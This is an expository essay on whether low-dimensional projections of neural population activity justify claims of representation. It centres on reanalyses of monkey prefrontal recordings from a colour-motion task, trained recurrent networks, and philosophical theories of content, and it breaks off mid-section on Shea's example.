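# Low-dimensional projections of neural activity as evidence of representation, in brains and in trained networks

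## What a projection shows and what a claim about representation adds

Neuroscientists often record hundreds of neurons at once while an animal performs a task. To make sense of the recording, they use dimensionality reduction methods to compress it into a few numbers per moment, then plot the result. Position along some direction in the plot often follows the strength of a stimulus or the choice the animal is about to make. Researchers then tend to say that the neurons *represent* the stimulus or the choice. People who study artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, have adopted both the methods and this use of the word.

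Researchers disagree about whether an orderly plot justifies the word "representation". The plot describes recorded numbers and depends on how someone chose to compress them. Representation ordinarily involves more than that. For example, a street map represents a town, people use it to get around, and it can be wrong. The difference between the two claims is easiest to see in a recording of two neurons, the smallest possible case.

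### Population activity as a point in space

Suppose an experimenter records N neurons. At each moment, every neuron has a firing rate, in spikes per second. Using the N rates as coordinates, we can plot the population's activity as one point in a space with one axis per neuron. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, call this the state space. As the activity changes during a trial, the point traces a path. We can describe an artificial network the same way, using each unit's output (its activation) as one coordinate, and Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, treat brains and networks together on that basis.

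The space usually has far more axes than the task has variables. Jazayeri and Ostojic give the example of the primary motor cortex, where millions of neurons interact to control the few muscles involved in a movement. The rates must therefore be highly redundant, and the points occupy only a small part of the space.

Single neurons can be hard to interpret. In the prefrontal cortex, one cell may change its firing rate with the stimulus, the coming decision and the time since the trial began, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) tested whether cells fall into groups, some varying mostly with the stimulus and others mostly with the decision. Their clustering algorithm found only one cluster in each of four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats. Any simple account of what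 these areas carry would therefore have to describe combinations of neurons.

A projection reduces the activity of many neurons to one number at each moment. The analyst picks a direction in state space, which amounts to picking a weight for each neuron, then multiplies each neuron's firing rate by its weight and adds the results. What the projection shows depends on how the analyst picks the direction.

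### Principal components of two neurons

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the direction along which activity varies most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the previous ones, until none are left.

Take two neurons and measure their rates from their averages. Let each have a variance of 5, and let the covariance between them be 4, so that they mostly rise and fall together. The covariance matrix C then has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). A direction at angle θ to the first neuron's axis is the unit vector u = (cos θ, sin θ), and the variance of the activity projected onto it is

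uᵀCu = 5 cos²θ + 8 sin θ cos θ + 5 sin²θ = 5 + 4 sin 2θ.

This is largest at 45°, where it equals 9, and smallest at 135°, where it equals 1. The first principal component therefore points along (1, 1) and is, up to a scale factor, the sum of the two rates. The second points along (1, −1) and is their difference. Linear algebra gives the same answer faster. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). These vectors are the eigenvectors of C, the directions it scales without turning, and their eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The same method works for any number of neurons. The tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains that the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and that each eigenvalue is the variance its component captures.

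The total variance is 10, so the first component accounts for 90% of it. Analysts usually run PCA to keep the large components and drop the small ones, so here they would keep the sum and drop the difference.

In the same example, the animal now sees picture A or picture B on each trial, equally often. Picture A moves the activity 0.9 units up the difference axis, picture B moves it 0.9 units down, and neither affects the sum. The pictures then account for 0.81 of the difference axis's variance of 1, and noise accounts for the other 0.19. If the noise is normally distributed, guessing the picture from the sign of the difference is right about 98% of the time, and guessing from either neuron alone is right about 62% of the time. Guessing from the first component, the sum, is right only half the time, even though it has 90% of the variance, because the pictures don't affect it. The sum may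 instead follow the animal's arousal or how far the trial has progressed.

The example is contrived, but the pattern is common in real data. In all four data sets that Kobak and colleagues analysed, between 65% and 90% of the signal variance (the variance left after subtracting an estimate of the noise) came from activity that varied over the trial in the same way regardless of the stimulus or decision. *Task-dependent recurrent dynamics in visual cortex* reports that the top three components together explained more than 60% of the variance, but the paths for two tasks, categorisation and discrimination, largely overlapped in the space of those components.

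The recording equipment also affects what PCA finds. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* reports that changes over time made up nearly 99% of the variance in the first component when the data came from electrodes. When the data came from a fluorescent calcium indicator, the largest source of variance in that component was trial type, at roughly 45% or 60% depending on the version of the imaging. Changing only the instrument can therefore change which signal appears to dominate a population's activity, so a component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance.

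### Supplying the labels

PCA is an unsupervised method, meaning that it doesn't use labels for which picture was on the screen. A supervised method uses those labels to find the direction that fits them best.

Linear discriminant analysis is the classic example. It finds the direction along which the labelled groups are furthest apart relative to the scatter within each group. For the two neurons above, it would return the difference axis. With two groups, the direction is the inverse of the noise covariance matrix multiplied by the vector joining the group averages.

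Because of that inverse, a neuron can get a large weight even if it does not respond to the pictures. Suppose the noise has variances of 5 and covariance 4, and this time the picture affects only neuron 1. The best weights are then in the proportion 5 to −4. Weighting neuron 2 negatively helps cancel the fluctuation it shares with neuron 1, so the groups are about 1.7 times further apart, in units of noise, than they are on neuron 1 alone. *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021) makes the general point that signal and noise together define the informative direction. One should therefore not infer from a discriminant's weights which neurons respond to the stimulus.

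Regression onto task variables works in the opposite direction. The analyst predicts each neuron's firing rate from the quantities that varied in the experiment (for instance, rate = β₀ + β₁ × stimulus + β₂ × decision), collects the coefficients for one variable across all the neurons into a vector, and scales that vector to unit length. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) gives this as a standard way to define a direction fitted so that position along it follows one task variable, which one may call a task axis.

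Methods that use task labels to choose components can leave most of the variance unexplained. Kobak and colleagues applied supervised methods and principal component analysis to 832 prefrontal neurons from monkeys that felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and had to report which had the higher frequency. Each supervised method gave one component for the first vibration and one for the decision, and the two together explained only 22% or 23% of the variance, depending on the method. The first six principal components explained 69% but mixed stimulus, decision and time, and their plots look very different from the supervised ones.

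Supervised axes can also distort distances. In a small illustration from the same paper, stimuli 1 and 2 evoke similar activity and stimulus 3 evokes very different activity, yet the discriminant axis spaces all three evenly because even spacing helps tell them apart. The plot therefore doesn't show how similar the three responses are. The paper proposes demixed PCA as a compromise. Its axes are chosen to reconstruct the averages for each task variable separately, whereas those of ordinary PCA are chosen to reconstruct the activity itself. On these data, demixed PCA explained almost as much variance as PCA while keeping the variables nearly unmixed.

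A supervised method will return an axis for whatever variable the analyst names. With more neurons than trials, some direction will separate even randomly shuffled labels. Careful analysts therefore test the axis on held-out trials and compare its performance with that of axes fitted to shuffled data. These checks help rule out chance results, but they can't distinguish the named variable from another that varies with it. If shape and colour always varied together in the experiment, an axis fitted to shape will pass both checks even if the neurons respond only to colour.

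### One dimension or two?

PCA counts linear dimensions, but neural activity can lie on a curve. For example, if the firing rates of two neurons, measured from their averages, are cos θ and sin θ, where θ is an angle such as the direction an animal faces, then the activity lies on a circle. The circle's intrinsic dimension is one, because each point on it can be located using θ alone. Its embedding dimension is two, because the smallest flat space that contains a circle is a plane.

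PCA on an evenly sampled circle returns two components with half the variance each, as it would for a round cloud produced by two unrelated variables. If a third and a fourth neuron are added with rates cos 2θ and sin 2θ, the ring bends into extra dimensions and PCA returns four components with equal variance, although all four rates still depend on one angle. Finding the ring itself takes a nonlinear method, and Chung and Abbott warn that many of these methods fail when the underlying shape is complicated.

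Jazayeri and Ostojic hypothesize that, in brains, the intrinsic dimension reflects what information the population carries, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit arranges that information for further processing. The terms themselves describe only the geometry of the activity.

Neuroscientists call such a curve or surface a manifold, although noisy data rarely form one in the mathematical sense. Bayones and colleagues want to reserve the word for cases with extra evidence that the shape recurs across sessions or animals, has curvature or topology that a flat projection misses, and constrains what the population can do. They call anything else that a linear method produces a subspace. The stricter usage is useful because an analyst can define a subspace for any recording.

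### Vehicle, content and error

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the physical state or pattern that does the representing, from its content, which is what the vehicle represents. With a street map, the vehicle is a pattern of ink and the content is the layout of the town. Researchers who work on artificial networks often use "feature" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. A projection picks out a pattern of activity, so at best it identifies a candidate vehicle. The experimenter supplies the label on the plot's axis, and needs a further argument to show that the pattern represents what the label names.

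That argument has to address error. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that any good theory of content must account for the capacity to misrepresent, because misrepresentation helps explain behaviour. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire according to where the rat is, and the rat relies on them to find its way to food. If the cells fire as they would at some other place, the misrepresentation explains why the rat sets off in the wrong direction and fails to reach the food.

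In the example of the two neurons and the two pictures, the difference between the neurons has the wrong sign on about 2% of trials. The plot can't show whether the population misrepresented the picture on those trials, because it is the same whether or not the brain uses the difference. If later cells act on the sign, and the animal presses the wrong button as a result, it is natural to say that the population misrepresented the picture. If nothing in the brain ever uses the difference, then an experimenter guessed wrongly and the brain made no mistake.

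Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, makes a similar point with tree rings. A forester can tell a tree's age by counting its rings, but nothing in the tree uses their number, so the rings represent nothing *to the tree*.

A pattern of activity must get its content partly from correlation, in the sense that it makes what it is about more probable, as smoke makes fire more probable. But correlation alone can't determine which content the pattern has. Any neural state correlates with many things, and usually most strongly with the activity of other neurons. A state that makes an eagle likely also makes "an eagle or a crow" even more likely. If everything that triggers the state counts towards its content, the state can never be wrong.

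Another proposal appeals to structural correspondence, in which relations among the vehicles match relations among the things represented, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The idea is attractive to anyone who has found a ring of activity that matches a ring of compass headings. But Shea points out that under any pairing of neural states with things in the world, every relation among the things has a corresponding relation among the states. He therefore counts only relations that make a systematic difference to later processing. Hippocampal cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and on Shea's reading the rat uses this to compare routes. The cells' positions within their layer of tissue make no such difference, so they would not count even if they matched the layout of the room.

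The most popular family of theories, teleosemantics, bases the standard of correctness on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is only to pump, so it malfunctions if it fails to pump but not if it is silent. Similarly, a neural state misrepresents when the conditions it needs to perform its function don't hold. Shea extends the idea to task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly across varied circumstances, and that were either intended by a designer or stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback or their contribution to the organism's own survival. On his account, the correlations and correspondences that fix content are the ones that explain how the system achieves those outcomes. As a rough test, he asks which candidate correlation, if strengthened, would most directly raise the chance of success.

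If something like this is right, content depends on history and behaviour, and a plot of activity leaves out most of both, though it may keep some trace of them. For one of their data sets, Kobak and colleagues had recordings from before the monkeys were trained, when the animals saw the same squares on the screen but had no decision to make. The leading stimulus component was much the same as after training, but the components related to memory and decisions were missing.

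It is also possible that no representation is involved. As Martínez notes, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, instead of calculating where it will land. The fielder then doesn't need to represent the landing point. Activity in the fielder's brain might still correlate with the landing point, because the running does.

### Four properties, and which of them a projection reaches

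In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence that neuroscientists give when they say that a response r represents a feature s into four kinds: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They leave aside what a representation ultimately is. The definitions of the first three kinds use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H of a variable measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. The mutual information I(s;r) measures how much knowing r reduces uncertainty about s.

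Sensitivity is I(s;r) divided by H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Projections give their best evidence about sensitivity. In the two-neuron example, the uncertainty about which picture was shown is one bit. Guessing from the sign of the difference, with 98% success, leaves about 0.14 bits, so the sensitivity is at least 0.86. Any result of this kind is a lower bound, since a better decoder might extract more information. For the same reason, a failure to decode shows little, because the analyst may have kept the wrong component.

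Specificity divides the same mutual information by H(r), so it measures how much of the variation in the *response* the feature accounts for. Entropy is hard to estimate for continuous firing rates, so researchers often use the share of variance explained instead. By that measure, the pictures account for 0.81 of the 10 units of variance in the two neurons together, or 8%. If the response is defined as the difference coordinate alone, they account for 81%, although the neurons' activity is the same. A projection can make activity look highly specific because the analyst has discarded everything else, and it cannot show whether the brain discards it too.

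A response is invariant to some other feature n if changing n while holding s fixed does not change the response. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with apples. In a variety where the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones do not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. A variety that can be green when ripe makes it possible to tell the two responses apart. A projection can therefore demonstrate invariance only to features that the experimenter thought of and varied independently of s. Testing such features can take a field a long time. Researchers have shown that parietal responses to the number of items in a display are invariant to several low-level visual features, and even to whether the items are seen or heard. Other studies, however, have found that the number a patch of cortex responds to most strongly shifts with the size of the items.

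Functionality is the requirement that the brain use the information, which a projection alone cannot show. "Use implies causality," as Pohl and colleagues put it, and a recording by itself contains only correlations. An area that merely receives signals from the cells that drive the choice will carry information about the stimulus and the choice, and will yield clear task axes, without contributing to the choice. It helps somewhat to hold the stimulus constant and check whether chance fluctuations in the neural response predict what the animal does, but unrecorded cells may still be driving both the fluctuations and the behavior.

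An intervention closes the gap between a projection and a claim about representation by changing the neural activity directly while the stimulus stays the same. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated neurons in the middle temporal area of monkeys, a region whose cells respond to visual motion. When they stimulated cells that preferred a particular direction, the monkeys' reports of what they had seen shifted towards that direction. Even a clean plot of the same cells' activity could not have shown that it affected the monkeys' reports.

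Defenders of linear projections can reply that a downstream neuron plausibly does something close to taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear projection describes a readout that the brain could perform. A linear decoder is then a modest hypothesis about how neural activity is used, as well as a measure of its sensitivity. The reply is fair, but it supports only the possibility of such a readout. Jazayeri and Ostojic see no reason to assume in advance that higher brain areas rely on the decoders that experimenters happen to fit.

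## Colour and motion judgements in monkey prefrontal cortex

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques to judge either the colour or the motion of the same dots. They reported that the feature the animals were ignoring moved the population activity about as far as the feature they were using. When a population carries both features, an experimenter can fit a task axis to each, although only one guides the choice. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues then trained an artificial network on the same problem to work out how the ignored feature could affect the activity so much without guiding the choice. Other researchers have since reanalysed the recordings and proposed rival mechanisms, some of which reproduce the original plots equally well.

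### The dots, the rule and the recordings

Each trial began with the monkey fixing its gaze on a mark at the centre of a screen. Two targets appeared, one red and one green, followed by a patch of moving red and green dots shown for 750 milliseconds. After a delay the mark vanished, and the monkey reported its decision by looking at one of the targets. If the mark was a yellow square, the monkey earned a reward by choosing the target in the direction of the motion, and if it was a blue cross, by choosing the target that matched the colour of most of the dots. The red and green targets swapped sides at random, so the monkey could not learn to link a colour with a side.

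Mante and colleagues set the strength, or coherence, of each feature to one of three levels in either direction. For monkey A these averaged 5%, 15% and 50% for motion and 6%, 18% and 50% for colour. The 36 resulting displays appeared under both rules, and in half of them colour and motion favoured opposite targets. Monkey A completed 163,187 trials over 80 sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 over 60. Both animals' choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and much less on the other.

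The electrodes were in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select and start eye movements. They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which can mix spikes from several neighbouring cells. The great majority of these units came from separate sessions, so the experimenters had to assemble the population afterwards. They averaged each unit's firing over all trials of one kind and treated the list of averages as one point in state space. They did not observe any of these patterns on a single trial, and the averaging hides any fluctuations the cells shared.

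Individual units showed mixed selectivity for the coming choice, the rule and the strength of both features. Some units followed only one variable, but they lay on a continuum with the rest. Kobak and colleagues later found much the same pattern in other recordings.

### Fitting one axis to each variable

The method, targeted dimensionality reduction, combines PCA with regression onto task variables. It starts by regressing each unit's firing rate on choice, motion, colour and context (the rule in force), with separate coefficients for each moment in the trial. The regression used both correct and incorrect trials. Displays in which colour and motion conflicted helped separate the effect of a choice from that of the evidence for it. The result is one vector of coefficients for each variable.

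Because single coefficients are noisy, Mante and colleagues ran PCA on the averaged responses from correct trials, kept the first 12 components, and discarded the part of each coefficient vector that lay outside the space those components span. For each variable, they then took the vector from the moment when it was longest.

The last step makes the four vectors perpendicular to one another. The choice vector keeps its direction, and the motion vector loses its component along choice. If the choice vector were (1, 0) and the motion vector (0.6, 0.8), the motion axis would become (0, 1), and the 0.6 would be attributed to choice. The right angles in the published plots therefore come from the method, and only the angles before this step carry information about the neurons. In monkey F the colour and choice coefficients were strongly correlated, so the subtraction left little of the colour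 vector, and the colour axis explained only a small fraction of the variance.

The name "colour axis" can also mislead, because position along the axis depends on whether the dots' colour favours the target in the part of the visual field to which the recorded neurons respond, rather than on whether the dots are red or green. Because the targets swapped sides, mostly red dots pushed the activity one way on some trials and the opposite way on others. If the activity along this axis represents anything, its content is closer to "the colour favours that location" than to "red".

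The trajectories were reliable. When Mante and colleagues split the trials into two sets and repeated the analysis on each, the responses from one set explained 94% of the variance in the other. They also refitted the motion, colour and context axes at every moment of the dot display, and these time-varying axes explained about as much variance as the fixed ones.

### The ignored feature still moved the activity

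Plotted on these axes, the activity starts near the centre when the dots appear and drifts along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. Along the way, motion pushes it out along the motion axis and colour along the colour axis. A stronger feature pushes it further, and the side it moves to depends on which target the feature favours. By the time the dots vanish, the path has curved back towards the choice axis. Mante and colleagues therefore interpreted position along the motion and colour axes as momentary evidence, and position along the choice axis as the evidence accumulated so far.

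Changing the rule shifted all the paths along the context axis, but it hardly changed the directions of the other three axes and only weakly affected how far each feature moved the activity. Strong motion that monkey A was ignoring moved the activity further along the motion axis than medium motion that it was using, even though the ignored motion had almost no effect on the animal's choices and the medium motion had a large effect.

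In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the population was sensitive to motion under both rules, but motion guided the choice under only one. An experimenter who saw only the motion axis could not have told which rule the monkey was following.

Mante and colleagues used the plots to test three explanations of how the monkey ignores a feature. The most widely accepted explanation is that earlier brain areas filter out the irrelevant feature before it reaches prefrontal cortex, and the relevant feature pushes activity straight along the choice axis. The paths would then be straight, and motion would have no effect on them when the monkey was ignoring it. Alternatively, the motion input might change direction with the rule, so that it pointed along the choice axis only when motion mattered. Or the motion input might keep the same direction while the choice axis turned. The researchers simulated a population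 for each explanation and analysed it in the same way, and the three resulting plots were clearly different.

None of the three accounts matched the motion data from either monkey or the colour data from monkey A. In those data, ignored features still strongly affected neural activity, the activity followed curved paths, and the axes barely rotated. The colour data from monkey F were ambiguous, because colour moved that animal's activity mostly along the choice axis, as early filtering would predict.

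### A network trained on the same task

In the recordings, the same motion input seemed to enter the same population in the same direction under both rules, yet it changed the choice under only one. To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network, one whose units feed back onto each other. Every unit received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two inputs indicating the rule. They started with random connections and adjusted the weights until a weighted sum of the units' activity ended each trial at +1 or −1, according to the relevant feature, but they did not specify how the network should ignore the other feature.

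The trained network's trajectories resembled the monkeys' in all four main respects: the gradual drift along the choice axis, the deflections by both features, the stable axes and the separation by rule. Because the researchers knew every connection, they could look for the network's fixed points, the patterns of activity that stay constant when the motion and colour inputs are off. These lay roughly along a line parallel to the choice axis, with a different line for each rule. Activity displaced along the line stays at its new position, while activity displaced in any other direction quickly returns to the line. Such a line attractor can store a running total. Each line had a stable point at either end, one for each choice.

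The researchers then gave the network brief pulses of motion or colour. A motion pulse initially pushed the activity along the line by a similar amount under both rules. As the activity relaxed back to the line, it moved further in the direction of the push if motion was relevant, but returned to where it had been before the push if motion was irrelevant.

A system with two coordinates is enough to show how this works. Let c be position along the choice axis and m position along the motion axis, and let them change according to

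dc/dt = km,  dm/dt = −m.

With no input, m decays to zero and c stops changing, so every point with m = 0 is a fixed point and the c axis is a line attractor. Suppose a motion pulse puts the system at c = 0.5, m = 1. As m decays, it adds a total of k to c, so the system comes to rest at c = 0.5 + k. If k is 1 when motion is relevant and −0.5 when it is irrelevant, the pulse has a lasting effect of 1.5 in the first case and none in the second, even though the immediate push along the choice axis was 0.5 in both.

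After a pulse (p, q), the activity settles at c = p + kq, the dot product of the pulse and the vector s = (1, k). Mante and colleagues call s the selection vector. It is the left eigenvector of the dynamics with eigenvalue zero, and the corresponding right eigenvector gives the direction of the line attractor. When the two point in different directions, an input's overlap with the choice axis does not determine how much of it the network adds to the total. The full network's connections are fixed after training, but the input that signals the rule moves the units to a different operating range. This turns the selection vector so that it is perpendicular to the input for the irrelevant feature.

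The evidence for line attractors and selection vectors comes entirely from the network. The recordings from the monkeys gave averaged paths, and the network showed one way to produce similar ones. Nobody delivered pulses to the monkeys' neurons or measured how their activity relaxed. The paths also differed, in that the network's activity stayed displaced along the motion and colour axes for as long as the inputs lasted, while the monkeys' activity returned towards the choice axis before the dots disappeared. Another version of the network, trained without internal noise and only on strong stimuli, developed a single unstable balance point in place of the line attractor and still ignored the irrelevant feature in the same way.

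The network could not filter its inputs. The researchers fed it motion and colour signals of the same strength under both rules, so it had to solve the task through its recurrent dynamics. They did this because the projections seemed to show stable inputs. The network therefore shows that late selection can work, but it is not independent evidence that the monkeys' inputs were stable.

### More than one axis for each variable

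One difference between the monkeys and the network turns out to depend partly on the decision to fit one axis per variable. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed 762 units from monkey A and 640 from monkey F with a model that lets each variable have several. It describes the table Y of firing rates, with a row for each neuron and a column for each moment, as

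Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + noise.

Here x₁ is the value of the first task variable on that trial, the columns of W₁ are the directions in state space along which that variable affects activity, and S₁ gives the time course along each direction. Mante and colleagues in effect allowed one column per variable. Aoi and colleagues added columns one at a time, using a criterion that weighs better prediction against extra parameters. Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A.

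With the extra dimensions, the motion and colour signals no longer faded. They first grew along one direction, close to the original axis, and then rotated into others. A signal that rotates away from an axis shrinks in the projection onto that axis even if its overall size stays the same, which is why the signals had seemed to fade in the 2013 plots. This weakens one of the reasons for calling the motion signal momentary evidence, since a signal that lasts through the whole display could also be a memory of what the monkey saw.

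Rotation can arise from the analysis alone, so Aoi and colleagues compared the rotation in the recordings with that in 100 surrogate data sets that had the same means and the same covariances across time, neurons and conditions. In monkey A, the motion, colour, choice and context signals all rotated more than in the surrogate data. In monkey F, most of the signals did too, but colour showed no clear rotation.

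Aoi and colleagues also decoded the stimulus and the choice from held-out trials, again assembled from units recorded on different days. They could decode motion accurately within about 150 milliseconds and colour within about 200. After 300 to 350 milliseconds, they could decode the coming choice with better than 95% accuracy. This was less than halfway through the display and at about the time the choice signal began to rotate. The later activity may therefore reflect a decision already made or the plan for an eye movement, and they doubt that these data can separate the two.

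The errors provide evidence about misrepresentation. On monkey A's error trials with the weakest stimuli, the decoded value of the relevant feature had the wrong sign on average, but the decoded rule was correct. The monkey seems to have known which feature to judge but misjudged it. A signal that is wrong in the same direction as the behaviour is better evidence of representation than one that only follows the stimulus, though the evidence is still correlational.

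Aoi and colleagues also found activity that followed the strength of the motion or colour regardless of its direction. The 2013 regression had no term for strength alone, so it could not have returned an axis for it.

### Changing the inputs or the recurrent dynamics

The strongest challenge to the 2013 interpretation came from models fitted directly to the recordings. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, described the population with a small hidden state x that evolves in discrete steps,

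x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where u is the input from the dots, B sets the directions in which the input pushes the state, and A is the recurrent dynamics. A further matrix converts x into the firing rates of the recorded units. The fitting procedure estimated the inputs from the data as well, where the 2013 network had received inputs designed by hand.

One class of models let only A differ between the two rules, which is the kind of solution the 2013 network had learned. A second class let only B differ. The researchers judged each class by how well it predicted conditions left out of the fitting. The two did equally well, and letting both matrices differ brought no improvement. A model in which neither could differ did much worse. The best models explained 27% of the variance in the units' unsmoothed responses, about as much as a more flexible model that was not constrained to linear dynamics.

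Both classes also reproduced the original trajectories on the original axes, including the apparently stable deflections by the ignored feature. In the models with changing inputs, the motion input was on average 38% weaker when irrelevant than when relevant, and the colour input was 22% weaker. The input directions also rotated between rules, by about 33° for motion and 25° for colour. Mante and colleagues had judged the reduction in input strength too small to explain the behaviour, but they had not considered a modest reduction combined with a modest rotation.

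A modest turn in an input's direction can greatly change its lasting effect, which is its dot product with the selection vector s. This product can fall to zero because either s or the input turns. Suppose s stays fixed and the relevant input lies at 60° to it. Turning the input another 30° away makes it perpendicular to s and removes its lasting effect. An axis fitted to both rules together would lie midway between the two input directions, 15° from each, so inputs of equal strength would have equal projections onto it. A plot of these projections would show the same input under both rules, although the turn alone had removed the input's lasting effect under one of them.

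Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both classes of model to a trained network whose inputs were fixed by design. The two again fitted equally well, so goodness of fit could not identify the mechanism even when it was known. However, the models with changing inputs needed unusual settings to match the network, such as a very large number of hidden dimensions. Neither class needed such settings to fit the monkeys' neurons.

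The models predict different responses to a small disturbance of the activity at the start of the dot display. The disturbance should simply fade if selection happens in the inputs, whereas disturbances in several directions should grow before they fade if it happens in the recurrent dynamics. Models that change both matrices fall in between. In simulations, the difference was consistent across 100 fitted models of each class.

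The fitted models also suggest that a line attractor is too simple a description of this area. Between 35% and 55% of their modes, the independent patterns into which the dynamics decompose, decayed slowly enough to hold information over much of the trial, compared with 20% to 22% for the trained network. Evidence about the choice first appeared in modes that rotated and faded quickly, then moved to slower ones that hardly rotated. Aoi and colleagues had analysed the same recordings and placed the rotation later.

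### A circuit in which context inhibits the irrelevant feature

In another reanalysis, *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) came to the opposite conclusion about the ignored feature. They argue that fitting axes to correlations tends to find signals the brain does not use. They looked instead for a small circuit that could both generate the recorded activity and perform the task. It has eight nodes: one for each rule, two each for motion and colour, and two for the choice. The nodes excite or inhibit one another, and a matrix maps their activity onto the recorded neurons.

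Langdon and Engel first tried the method on trained networks of 50 units. In the fitted circuit, the node for each rule inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature, so the motion rule suppressed colour and vice versa. When they weakened the connections in the full network that corresponded to the motion rule's inhibition of colour, colour began to influence the network's choices on motion trials, as the small circuit had predicted. All the solutions they found across 200 trained networks relied on suppression, although the details varied.

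Langdon and Engel fitted the circuit to recordings of 727 neurons from monkey A and 574 from monkey F, and it again showed suppression. On its axes, colour and motion were each significantly weaker when irrelevant, in both animals. Refitting the model with all connections between the nodes set to zero gave different axes in the same recordings, on which the irrelevant feature was much less suppressed, as in 2013. The population contains both kinds of direction, and the assumptions of the analysis determine which kind appears in the plot.

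One reason to prefer the circuit's axes is that they capture 11.0% of the total variance in neural activity in monkey A and 7.0% in monkey F, compared with 0.6% and 1.1% without the connections. These shares are still small, and the error trials are better evidence. When the two features favoured opposite targets and the monkey chose wrongly, the irrelevant feature was less suppressed than on correct trials. Aoi and colleagues had traced monkey A's errors to misjudging the relevant feature, but they looked at the weakest stimuli, and a monkey can make both kinds of mistake.

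The most direct comparison of the two kinds of axis comes from a trained network. Langdon and Engel fitted a linear decoder to read motion from the network's activity. Activity along the decoder's axis reflected motion at full strength even when the network ignored motion. Stimulating the units along that axis barely changed the network's choices, but stimulation of the same size along the small circuit's motion axis clearly shifted them. An axis can therefore work well for a decoder even if the system hardly uses it. It is unknown whether this is true of the motion axis in the monkeys, because none of the experiments described here stimulated these neurons along either axis.

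The small circuit also calls for some caution. It has only two nodes for each feature, and its only nonlinearity is a threshold below which a node is silent, so silencing the irrelevant nodes is an obvious way for it to solve the task. Langdon and Engel partly address this concern with a control in which they shuffled the neural responses between conditions and refitted the circuit many times. The refitted circuits could still do the task, but their connections varied more, so the real recordings constrain the circuit beyond what the task requires. Suppression is therefore a serious candidate, but the control doesn't rule out mechanisms that an eight-node circuit cannot express.

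Suppression and the selection vector may be compatible explanations. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their own networks and regard them as a local, linear description of the same inhibition. Similarly, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues note that nonlinear dynamics inside prefrontal cortex could change the strength and direction of an input, which might appear in a linear model as a change in the external input. The distinction between inputs and recurrent dynamics then depends partly on where the modeller draws the boundary of the circuit.

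### Different animals may use different mixtures

Individuals may use different mechanisms to perform the same computation. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan and colleagues (2025) trained many rats on a new task that required them to select and accumulate evidence according to context. Under assumptions that monkey and rat data support, they show mathematically that three dynamical solutions can perform this computation, and that every network that performs it uses some combination of them. Neural and behavioural analyses both found substantial differences between rats, although all performed well. The theory also predicted a specific link between an animal's behaviour and its neural activity, which the data supported.

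A little algebra shows why mixtures are to be expected. Let an input b and selection vector s take the values b₁ and s₁ when the feature is relevant, and b₂ and s₂ when it is not. The difference in lasting effect is

s₁·b₁ − s₂·b₂ = s̄·(b₁ − b₂) + (s₁ − s₂)·b̄,

where the bars denote averages over the two contexts. The first term comes from changing the input and the second from changing the recurrent dynamics. An animal needs the sum to be large, and good performance places no demand on how the two terms share the work.

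Pagan and colleagues conclude that existing recordings and models are compatible with the full range of combinations. Monkeys A and F may be an example, since colour appeared so differently in their activity, but two animals are too few to distinguish individual variation from differences in training or electrode placement.

The 2013 projections count against some mechanisms. Motion information reached the recorded area even when the monkeys were ignoring it, which rules out complete filtering at an earlier stage, and neither the motion axis nor the choice axis turned much between rules. But the projections cannot show whether the recurrent dynamics changed, the inputs modestly weakened and turned, or both. They also cannot show whether the motion signal on the fitted axis drives the choice when motion matters or is a by-product that happens to be easy to decode.

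## The argument that projections along task variables are enough

The philosopher Daniel Burnston argues in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* (2020) that the analyses behind plots like those of Mante and colleagues are "sufficient to ground the description of the system in representational terms". He reaches this conclusion by disagreeing with Shea about whether each content needs its own part of the brain. Both are vehicle realists, meaning they take vehicles to be real parts or patterns of the brain, and both think vehicles get their content from relations to the world that help the brain perform its tasks.

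### A separate vehicle for each step

Shea explains his account with an imaginary machine that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One component, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, tracks the location of the source. A third takes the difference, δ = t − r, and a fourth sets the machine's speed according to δ. If the machine is at 3 and the source is at 10, δ is 7, and the machine keeps moving until δ is zero. If r is always two units too high, the machine stops two units short, at position 8, because it misrepresents its position and δ reaches zero too early.

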